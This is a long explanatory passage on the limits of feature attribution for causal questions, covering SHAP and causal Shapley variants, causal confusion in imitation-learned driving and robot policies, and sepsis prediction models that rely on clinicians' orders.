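Flaxman and colleagues also used data from a real marketing experiment. A retailer had randomly chosen which customers would receive an e-mail advertising men's merchandise and recorded who then visited its website. The researchers took the data on 42,613 customers and added five columns that could not have affected anyone's behaviour. One was an outcome leak, made by adding noise to the record of who visited. Another was a proxy, correlated with receiving the e-mail, and the other three were pure noise.

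A classifier trained on these data reached an AUC of 0.998, almost entirely because of the leak. SHAP ranked the leak first.

| Column | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome leak | 0 | 3.67 | 1.03 |
| Proxy for the e-mail | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Received the e-mail | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

FADO had the same error for the leak and did not detect the real effect of the e-mail. Its 95% interval for that effect, −0.06 to 0.09, excludes the true value and would have led a marketer to conclude that the e-mail did nothing.

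FADO also wrongly attributed effects to leaks in simulations that combined real features with artificial outcomes. The true effect was zero, but FADO's average estimates ranged from 0.35 to 1.12, depending on the setting. Ordinary regression did worse, with averages from 1.04 to 1.86. Regression did better on proxies, estimating almost no effect because it could control for the true causes, while FADO's estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.53.

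FADO's estimates for the treatment column in 124 real randomised trials had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. These trials assigned treatment at random, so comparing the two groups is enough to estimate the effect. The task therefore hardly tests whether FADO can tell causes from effects.

On the light tunnel that Kühne and colleagues also used, FADO gave its highest score, 0.92, to an infrared sensor that has no effect on the target. It gave the blue lamp, which has the largest true effect, only 0.66. The paper says that SHAP ranked the sensor first, but its published scores put the sensor third, behind the blue and green lamps. FADO's estimates for the sensors were unusually uncertain, and discarding its most uncertain estimates sharply reduced the average error.

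### Why data alone often cannot settle direction

Better training might correct some of these errors, but others would remain because the data do not contain the answer. Flaxman and colleagues show this with two variables, X and Y, which both have mean 0 and variance 1:

- In the first system, X causes Y, with Y = 0.6X + noise.
- In the second, Y causes X, with X = 0.6Y + noise.

If everything is normally distributed, both systems produce data with the same joint distribution, because the means, variances and correlation determine it and are the same in both. But the effect of X on Y, on the scale used above, is 1.2 in the first system and 0 in the second.

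A method that uses only the data must give the same estimate for both systems, however many rows there are. An estimate of 1.2 has a squared error of 0 in the first system and 1.44 in the second. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.36 in both.

This is also roughly what FADO learns to do. Training to minimise squared error moves its estimate towards the average effect across all the systems that could have produced the table, weighted towards those that were common in training. When the data don't determine the causal direction, the estimate therefore depends on which training systems the researchers chose, and it can differ from the true effect in every one of the possible systems.

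Non-normal distributions can reveal the direction of causation. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + U, where U is independent of X and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X is X, which leaves a remainder of U, and U is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is 0.75Y, which leaves a remainder of X − 0.75Y. This remainder is close to 1 when Y is just above zero and close to −0.5 when Y is near 2. Because it depends on Y, a linear system in which Y causes X with independent noise could not have produced these data.

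LiNGAM uses this kind of asymmetry, which explains why it performs almost perfectly with non-Gaussian noise and poorly with Gaussian noise. Its guarantee also requires linear relationships and no hidden common causes, and researchers often cannot check either condition. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) cites a general theorem that observational data almost never determine the causal model that produced them.

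Knowledge from outside the table can help identify which features are not causes. Anyone who knows that the leak in the e-mail data was recorded after the visit can rule it out as a cause of the visit without running an algorithm.

### Causal versions of the Shapley value

Several researchers have instead built a known causal graph into the Shapley value. The versions differ in whether they explain the prediction or the target, and in what they do with the other features. For our patient with C = 2, S = 6 and T = 2, they give these scores:

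| Version | Method | Exposure | Cough | Allergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Changes the model's inputs | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Conditional | Averages over cases with the same known values | 1.17 | 2 | −0.17 | 3 |
| Causal Shapley | Sets features in the world and averages the prediction | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Asymmetric | As conditional, but causes always come before their effects | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
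| cc-Shapley | Observes one feature and sets the others in the world | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| do-Shapley | Sets features in the world and averages the target | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only do-Shapley gives the symptom, a cough, an attribution of zero. Its attributions total 2, the expected severity if someone set all three features to the patient's values. The first four versions instead divide up the model's prediction of 3, so their attributions must include the cough's contribution to that prediction.

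Flaxman and colleagues gave two of these methods, do-Shapley and causal Shapley, the true equations of random systems. Do-Shapley's scores correlated with the true effects on the target at 0.94 to 0.98, and causal Shapley's at 0.52 to 0.77. Even perfect causal knowledge therefore does not make an explanation of the prediction Ŷ an explanation of the target Y.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, are mainly concerned with the negative score for the allergy. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

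glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. A patient with a glucose reading of 125 after 25 grams of carbohydrate has a 91% chance of having diabetes. If the same reading follows 60 grams, the chance is only 3%, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective.

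A true cause can also receive an attribution with the wrong sign. In a second synthetic example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes and also affects two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values for a high index are negative overall, because the high index explains away part of the blood-sugar readings.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley removes this distortion by setting the other features instead of observing them, which stops them from acting as colliders. A feature unrelated to the target then always gets a score of zero, as the allergy does in our table. The method is designed to keep the symptom's score, however, because a symptom is informative about the disease. Martin and Haufe object that do-Shapley gives every feature a score of zero when all the features are effects of the target. That result is correct for deciding what to change, although it is a drawback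 when looking for diagnostic markers.

Two other proposals from 2026 change what gets a score. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit among the arrows of the graph, which separates a feature's direct influence on the prediction from its influence through other features. The method aims to explain a model's output, not to estimate effects on the target.

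Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, start from a list of possible actions and divide their combined effect on the target among them. They also examine which features explain why a treatment helps some people more than others. In data from an experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th by SHAP but second for explaining differences in the bonus's effect. The ranking may not be reliable, because the bonus's estimated effect for a typical person averaged −0.15 over five runs of the analysis, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

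### What no ranking can do

All these causal versions need knowledge that the data may not supply. Lee and colleagues propose a Shapley value based on what would have happened to the same person had some of their features been different. They require the score to be zero for any feature that could not have affected the outcome, and to detect causes wherever possible. According to Flaxman and colleagues, a May 2026 version of this work proves that no method can meet all its requirements without causal assumptions. The two Gaussian systems above help show why. X should get a score of zero in one but not the other, and a method that has only the data cannot tell the two systems apart.

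*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies even to someone who only wants to understand the model. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the clinic that scores each cough on two equivalent scales could retrain its model and find that most of the weight had moved from one scale to the other. A ranking that stayed the same would then be wrong about at least one of the two models. The only way to keep the ranking both faithful and stable is to leave the two scales unranked. Conditional SHAP has the same problem if the two features have equal effects and matching positions in the causal graph.

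Within that limit, SHAP can give correct answers about one particular model. Flaxman and colleagues accept this and attribute the errors to the difference between the model and the world. The three variants of SHAP they tried gave similar results, but this is not evidence that the scores measure causal effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) likewise found that attribution methods agreed with one another but corresponded poorly with measured effects inside a neural network.

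The e-mail trial shows why explaining the model, rather than its target, is sometimes the right goal. SHAP gave the leaking column a score of 3.67 and no other column more than 0.13. These scores are useless for deciding how to attract customers, but a developer would learn from them that the classifier's near-perfect accuracy depends on a column that won't exist when the retailer has to decide whom to e-mail.

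## The brake light: a model that acts on its own predictions

A leak like the one in the e-mail trial can do more damage if it is still present when the model is used but has a different cause by then. This happens in imitation learning, where a model learns to drive a car, control a robot or play a game from recordings of an expert. The target Y is the expert's action in each recorded situation. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains an ordinary predictive model to predict that action from the sensor readings. The car or robot then carries out each prediction. Researchers call such a model a policy.

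### One light, two graphs

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings. On the road, only B drives well, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

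In the recordings, the light is a child of the target:

pedestrian → Y → light → Ŷ

The light is on exactly when the driver brakes, so the rule "brake if the light is on" makes no errors. Testing the model on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem, because the rule holds there too.

Once the model drives, Y is only what the expert would have done, and nobody carries it out. The light now responds to the model's output. Since the model needs the image before it can act, the light in the image shows its previous action:

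Ŷ at time t − 1 → light at time t → Ŷ at time t

With the learned rule, each output equals the previous one. A car that sets off with its brakes released will therefore never brake, even if someone steps into the road. If something else applied the brakes, the car would never release them.

In the four-variable system, the formula for the best prediction failed when someone intervened on a child of the target. Here, putting the model in control changes what causes the light, so the same kind of failure requires no outside intervention.

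### Traces of the previous action

Most experiments use a slightly different kind of feature, a trace of the previous action, such as the car's speed or the last few camera images. A trace that exists before the expert acts cannot be an effect of that action. It is correlated with it because the same circumstances lie behind both actions:

trace ← previous action ← pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian now → Y

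The pedestrian's present position blocks this path. If the expert responds only to the current scene, and the image shows that scene perfectly, the trace is outside the Markov blanket and an ideal model gives it no weight. Real models extract the scene from the image imperfectly, so they give the trace some weight, for the same reason that sick days got some weight when the record of the cough was noisy.

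The model can give the brake light a lot of weight, because the driver's actions rarely change from one image to the next. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and the camera takes 12 images a second. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in only two of the 720 images, when the braking starts and when it stops, so its accuracy is 99.7%. A model that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges 1% of the images scores lower on the recordings, although only this second model would ever begin to brake.

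*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists two well-known forms of this failure. In the inertia problem, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

When the model is in control, a trace depends on the model's own output, just as the light does. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because a developer can mask a brake light and lose nothing, but speed and past images also contain information a good driver needs, such as how far the car will travel before it stops or whether a cyclist has just disappeared behind a van.

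### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of such a trace on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit drawn on the screen in the games. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered screen in the games.

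Both policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations outside the training set. The policy without the extra input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while the policy with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had the lower validation loss (error on held-out demonstrations) but scored fewer points when it played, so a developer who chose by validation loss would have picked the worse player.

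The researchers added this input deliberately, so we can't tell from the experiments how common the problem is. They cite a more natural case, in which Wang, Devin and colleagues (*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, 2019) trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies learned from 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's navigation system. They received a front-facing image and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and in some versions the plan also showed the car's own past positions.

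| Overhead plan | Past positions shown | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at the top | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel at the top | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

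The paper uses "perplexity" to mean the average negative log-probability that a policy gives to the expert's actions on held-out recordings, so lower is better. An intervention occurs when the car gets stuck or stands still for 30 seconds and the game takes over. The paper gives no unit for the distance. In both versions of the plan, adding the past positions improved the predictions but roughly halved the distance the car could drive by itself.

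De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows as strong evidence of what they call causal misidentification, now better known as causal confusion. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed overfitting to the expert's driving. Either explanation fits the figures, because nobody checked whether the policies given past positions were repeating their own actions. The collision rates also varied widely, with a spread of 5.72 around the figure of 6.49.

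### Training a policy for every candidate graph

If we knew which inputs cause the expert's actions, we could remove the others. De Haan and colleagues propose a way to find out. With n input variables, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. Let G be a list of n ones and zeros that marks the causes in one such graph. They train a single network f on all the graphs together, minimising

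average over random G of loss(f(X ⊙ G, G), Y)

where X ⊙ G is the list of inputs with every variable outside the graph set to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish a variable that happens to be zero from one that is missing. With 30 variables, this one network contains more than a billion policies.

The paper offers two ways to choose between them. The first, which requires an expert, is to run a mixture of the policies, collect the situations in which they disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. For the car, an image of an empty road with the brake light on would be enough to distinguish the two rules. The method then favours graphs whose policies match the expert's answers.

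Without an expert, the method can use rewards. It picks a graph G, runs the corresponding policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. After each episode it fits a linear regression of reward on the entries of G, which gives each input variable a weight wᵢ. It then picks the next graph with probability proportional to exp(Σ wᵢGᵢ), so inputs associated with high rewards are included more and more often.

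With rewards, tens of episodes were enough for the method to close most of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper, and it kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. In Pong, it kept variables that encoded the ball and the paddles, and the variables it dropped included the digit.

The expert queries of de Haan and colleagues also worked in MountainCar and Hopper, but not in the Atari games. In MountainCar and Hopper, they took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard remedy, which needed hundreds of labels in the first and tens of thousands in the second to reach similar rewards. DAgger lets the policy act, asks the expert to label the resulting situations, and retrains on the enlarged data. In the new data, the brake light reflects the policy's action and not the expert's answer, so it loses its value as a predictor.

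Their method requires each input to be a separate variable that is either a cause or not. For the games, they first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself lowered performance. When they mixed the inputs of MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with episodes and from −140 to −165 with queries. Dropping whole variables also helps little with a variable like speed, which is both a trace of past braking and a good reason to brake earlier. They tested the remedy only on tasks with the artificial extra input.

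### When a model's own output counts as evidence

In those tasks, the policy receives the true causes of the expert's actions along with the misleading input. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, consider an expert who acts on information that the model never receives. Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so in the recordings whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. A model trained on these recordings has no way of telling which box to open, so it picks one at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half:

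P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1
P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The prize's location causes both the expert's choice and the outcome, so the expert's choice is evidence about the location. When the model chooses, the location doesn't influence the choice. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the error of still treating that choice as evidence about the location. They conclude that a model should treat its own past actions as interventions and learn only from their effects.

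A second example shows how the error builds up. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates this expert starts by giving every machine a probability of 0.2 of being the best. It plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, the new probability that machine 3 is the best is

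(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.077

The first calculation would be right if the expert had chosen the machine, since the expert's choice is stronger evidence for a machine than one loss is against it. But the model's choice was a guess. The chance that the model plays machine 3 again should fall from 20% to 14%, but the first calculation raises it to 27%. After four losses in a row on machine 3, the first calculation gives an 80% probability that it is the best machine, and the second gives 0.3%.

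Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds for each calculation. With the first, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine, and one of these played its wrong machine 19 times and won five times. With the second, all three runs ended up mostly playing the best machine.

More data or a larger model would not remove this error, because the model's predictions are correct for the recordings. The proposed solution is to let the model act during training and have the expert show what they would have done at each point. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert must also know the hidden fact. Recordings alone are generally not enough, because they don't contain the expert's response to a choice the expert never made. The problem is small if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

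A language model is in a similar position, because each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats that sentence as evidence about the menu. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that continues a text by naming the text's author. At the next step, the name is part of the input, as if someone who knew who the author was had written it.

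Experiments have found effects in this direction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that inserting more errors into the record of a language model's earlier turns made the model less accurate at turn 100, and that larger models that answer without a separate reasoning stage were still susceptible. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) attributes the growth of errors within a single response to the model's conditioning on its own output, and reports a stronger effect in larger models. Neither result establishes that self-delusion is the mechanism, because language models tend to continue any pattern in their input, including a pattern of mistakes.

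### Do current policies still copy?

Some models do this, or something closely related. After reviewing the literature, Guo and colleagues call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning", because each remedy has worked only for its own case. They also note that some researchers attribute these failures to feedback, in which a policy's small errors lead it into situations the expert never met, whatever inputs the policy uses.

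The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle, even though a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal representation whether an obstacle was present (AUC 0.998). On real recordings, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

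A large response to recent motion can be reasonable, because a car's speed limits where it can be in a few seconds. The collisions are better evidence of a fault. When the researchers put a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and let the model replan as it approached, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have prevented a collision. When they steered the plan away from the obstacle's exact position as the model generated it, the share of colliding paths fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, so the model was able to produce a plan that brakes. Recordings of ordinary driving would hardly have exposed the failure, because human drivers rarely get into such situations.

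Another driving model, *PixelPilot*, relies more on its cameras. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports a prediction error of 0.71 with images alone and 0.90 with only the car's own motion, whereas two earlier models did much better with motion alone.

The training method also matters. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners trained only on recordings drive worse when they receive information about the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. One such planner lost nearly 10 percentage points in simulated driving. The same kind of information helped a small network trained by driving in the simulator, where it was rewarded for staying close to the human driver's path. The car's motion during this training resulted from the network's own actions, so copying the previous action would not have earned a high reward. The planners also differ in design, so the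 training method may not explain the whole gap in results.

Robots that follow written directions through a building can show a similar inertia. *MOON* (2026) tested four policies for such robots in simulation, at the point where they had strayed from the route. Just after a step forward, a planner that knew the shortest path would have continued straight ahead in only 2% of cases, but the policies did so in 48%. Deleting their record of past images cut this to 11% and raised the rate at which they reached the goal from 13.7% to 28.6%. When the policies were on the correct route, the same deletion lowered their success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%.

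Shuffling the past images, or replacing them with images from another building, removed almost none of the harm, so these policies were not simply repeating what the record contained. The researchers suggest that the presence and length of a record influence the policy more than its content. In expert demonstrations, a long record always belongs to someone who is still on course.

Many robot arms avoid the problem because their policies have no memory. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best policies typically use only the current observation, because adding past observations has often made policies worse. A policy without memory cannot count how many spoonfuls of sugar it has already put in a cup.

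When policies of this kind do receive a history, they may now use it too little. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, first on the expert's demonstrations and then on a policy's own behaviour. They divided the error on the expert's actions by the error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are, as one would expect from copying. Older policies, which output a single best estimate, scored above 1, while diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, scored far below 1.

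A low ratio could partly reflect this randomness, which makes successive actions harder to predict. But when the diffusion policies were trained to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, the ratio came close to the expert's and their success rate roughly tripled. Strengthening the link to past actions therefore helped these policies, although de Haan and colleagues recommended the opposite.

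In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues doubt that long histories are as harmful as this suggests. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that the architecture Torne and colleagues had used does especially badly with long histories. With a different architecture and enough demonstrations, adding history did little or no harm in many tasks, but it still worsened performance on some tasks when the policies had half the usual number of demonstrations.

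Sobol Mark and colleagues also emphasise the data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations cover few of them. In one of their tasks, a robot has to enter a seven-digit password, so it must keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. They trained a policy to report this number explicitly. Its reports became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Even a policy trained to extract the right fact can rely on features that correlate with that fact only when an expert is in control.

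## Sepsis alerts: clinicians' actions as inputs

In imitation learning, the model replaces the expert, but hospital models are usually used alongside experts, and their inputs often include records of what those experts have just done. Such a record can be an outcome leak, like the column that researchers added to the e-mail trial, but it enters the data through ordinary clinical work.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use a model to alert clinicians to patients at risk. Let Y be whether a patient has sepsis or is developing it. Two routes lead from Y to the prediction:

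Y → vital signs and blood tests → Ŷ
Y → clinician's suspicion → orders for blood cultures and antibiotics → Ŷ

Clinicians notice things that the record lacks, such as a patient who looks grey or seems confused. Their orders are evidence of these observations, just as sick days were evidence of the unrecorded cough, so using the orders makes the model more accurate. If clinicians based their suspicion only on measurements in the record, the orders would add no information, and an ideal model would give them no weight.

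This extra accuracy is of little use to the clinician who placed the order. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and clinicians have ordered blood cultures, which test for bacteria, for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that flags everyone with an order catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags only 10% of the other patients. Its AUC is 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But clinicians already suspect sepsis in every patient it flags. The ten patients they have overlooked are among the 865 without an order. The model assigns all 865 a risk of 1.2%, well below the average of 5%, so its estimates are falsely reassuring for the patients who most need an alert.

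Orders also depend on things other than illness. If the hospital began taking cultures from every patient with a fever, the model would flag more patients, even though the number with sepsis would not have changed.

### The Epic Sepsis Model before treatment

Epic Systems sells electronic health records, and its sepsis model is one of the most widely used in US hospitals. The first version was a logistic regression. Its 50 inputs included medication orders, as Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* reports. In the training data, the onset of sepsis was the time when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and some of its inputs showed that they had already done so.

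Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how accurate the model was before clinicians acted. They used 77,582 adult hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital's threshold for an alert was 6. The researchers took the highest score in each stay before a cut-off time and calculated how well these scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

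| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | not given | 6% |
| Before any of the four kinds of order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after patients had met the criteria, so it greatly overstates the model's ability to predict sepsis. Even the second row includes many late predictions, because in 85% of sepsis cases a clinician had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, close to the rate in the whole population, so flagging patients at random would have worked about as well.

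The orders explain only part of the drop. Early in a stay there are fewer measurements, and the illness has had less time to show. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before any order, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that more than half of the drop in Epic's model came from predicting earlier.

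The scoring method may also help explain why the AUC fell below 0.5. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so their highest score often came from a short period. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, which may have given them more chances to reach a high score. The study is therefore better evidence that the alerts gave little early warning than of how much the model relied on orders.

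Epic's spokesperson replied that organisations using the same model with different workflows had reported benefits for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and released it in 2022. For this version, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

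Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They too moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

| Health system | AUC before the sepsis criteria | AUC before the first order | Median warning before the first order | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
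|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

The warning times are for correctly flagged patients, and the last column uses a threshold that catches 60% of cases before they meet the criteria. The earlier cut-off now makes little difference to the new version's measured accuracy, so most of that accuracy does not depend on predictions made after clinicians have acted.

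The new model does not account for the whole rise at Michigan, from 0.47 to 0.80. Wong and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited only the emergency department, many of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. On the same visits, the old model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.62 in the earlier study. The researchers also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because the patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count, which the new version needs to make reliable predictions in that first hour.

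Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits without showing its scores to clinicians, so the scores could not influence their orders. The AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when the researchers counted only predictions made before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It was 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, although the paper's discussion reports no significant deterioration. Average precision, which tends to rise with the proportion of cases, increased from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off. The lactate comparison therefore probably included a larger share of patients with sepsis, which makes the two AUCs hard to compare.

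The AUC depends heavily on the mix of patients. In about 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from there to the hospital, the AUC over all predictions was also only 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues report that the new version's inputs still include the medicines and procedures that patients have received. The model therefore still uses clinicians' actions, though it relies on them less than before.

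### Orders in the definition of sepsis

Removing every order from the inputs would not remove clinicians' judgement from the model, because orders also help to determine the label it learns to predict. Under the definition that Epic adopted, known as Sepsis-3, a patient must have both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics at around the same time. The graph therefore needs a separate node for the label:

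Y → clinician's suspicion → orders → recorded label

A patient whose sepsis nobody treats is recorded as not having it. If the model flags that patient, the evaluation counts the alert as a false alarm, even though an early warning should catch such cases.

The label may also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics, on average 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median warning before that onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems, so an alert that precedes this onset could still arrive after many clinicians would have wanted to start treatment. The comparison is rough, since clinicians reading a case description may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a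 busy ward.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A better-known medical example has a different causal structure. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, and one method learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern with a model that lets people inspect and edit how it uses each feature. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively, which reduced their death rate below that of other patients.

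Suppose the risks of death are as follows:

| | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 6% |
| No asthma | 12% | 4% |

If everyone with asthma gets intensive care and everyone else gets ordinary care, the records will show a death rate of 6% with asthma and 12% without. A model trained on these records predicts correctly as long as the hospital keeps its policy. But if the hospital uses the model to choose patients for ordinary care, it will choose those with asthma, and 20% of them will die.

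Asthma is a cause of the outcome here, whereas a blood culture order is an effect of the illness that the sepsis model is meant to detect. Restricting the pneumonia model to causes of death would keep asthma as an input and leave the error in place. The error arises because the model doesn't receive the treatment T, which comes after the prediction:

P(death | asthma) = Σ_T P(T | asthma) × P(death | asthma, T)

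Changing who gets intensive care replaces the factor P(T | asthma), so the learned probability no longer applies. The model correctly gives the total effect of asthma under the old policy. In this example, giving someone asthma would lower their risk from 12% to 6%, because they would then receive intensive care. It would be a mistake to assume that asthma carries this 6% risk under any treatment.

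### When clinicians act on the prediction

If clinicians change a patient's treatment because of a prediction, they add a new route to the graph:

Ŷ → treatment → Y

Here Y is a future outcome, such as death or septic shock. The prediction has become one of the causes of Y because clinicians act on it, and their actions can make the prediction more or less accurate.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. They give the example of a hospital that has been offering radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only patients whom a model expects to survive longest, namely those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With equal numbers of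 both kinds and some invented survival rates, the result might be:

| | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The policy withholds treatment from the only patients who would benefit from it. Because these patients now die sooner, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

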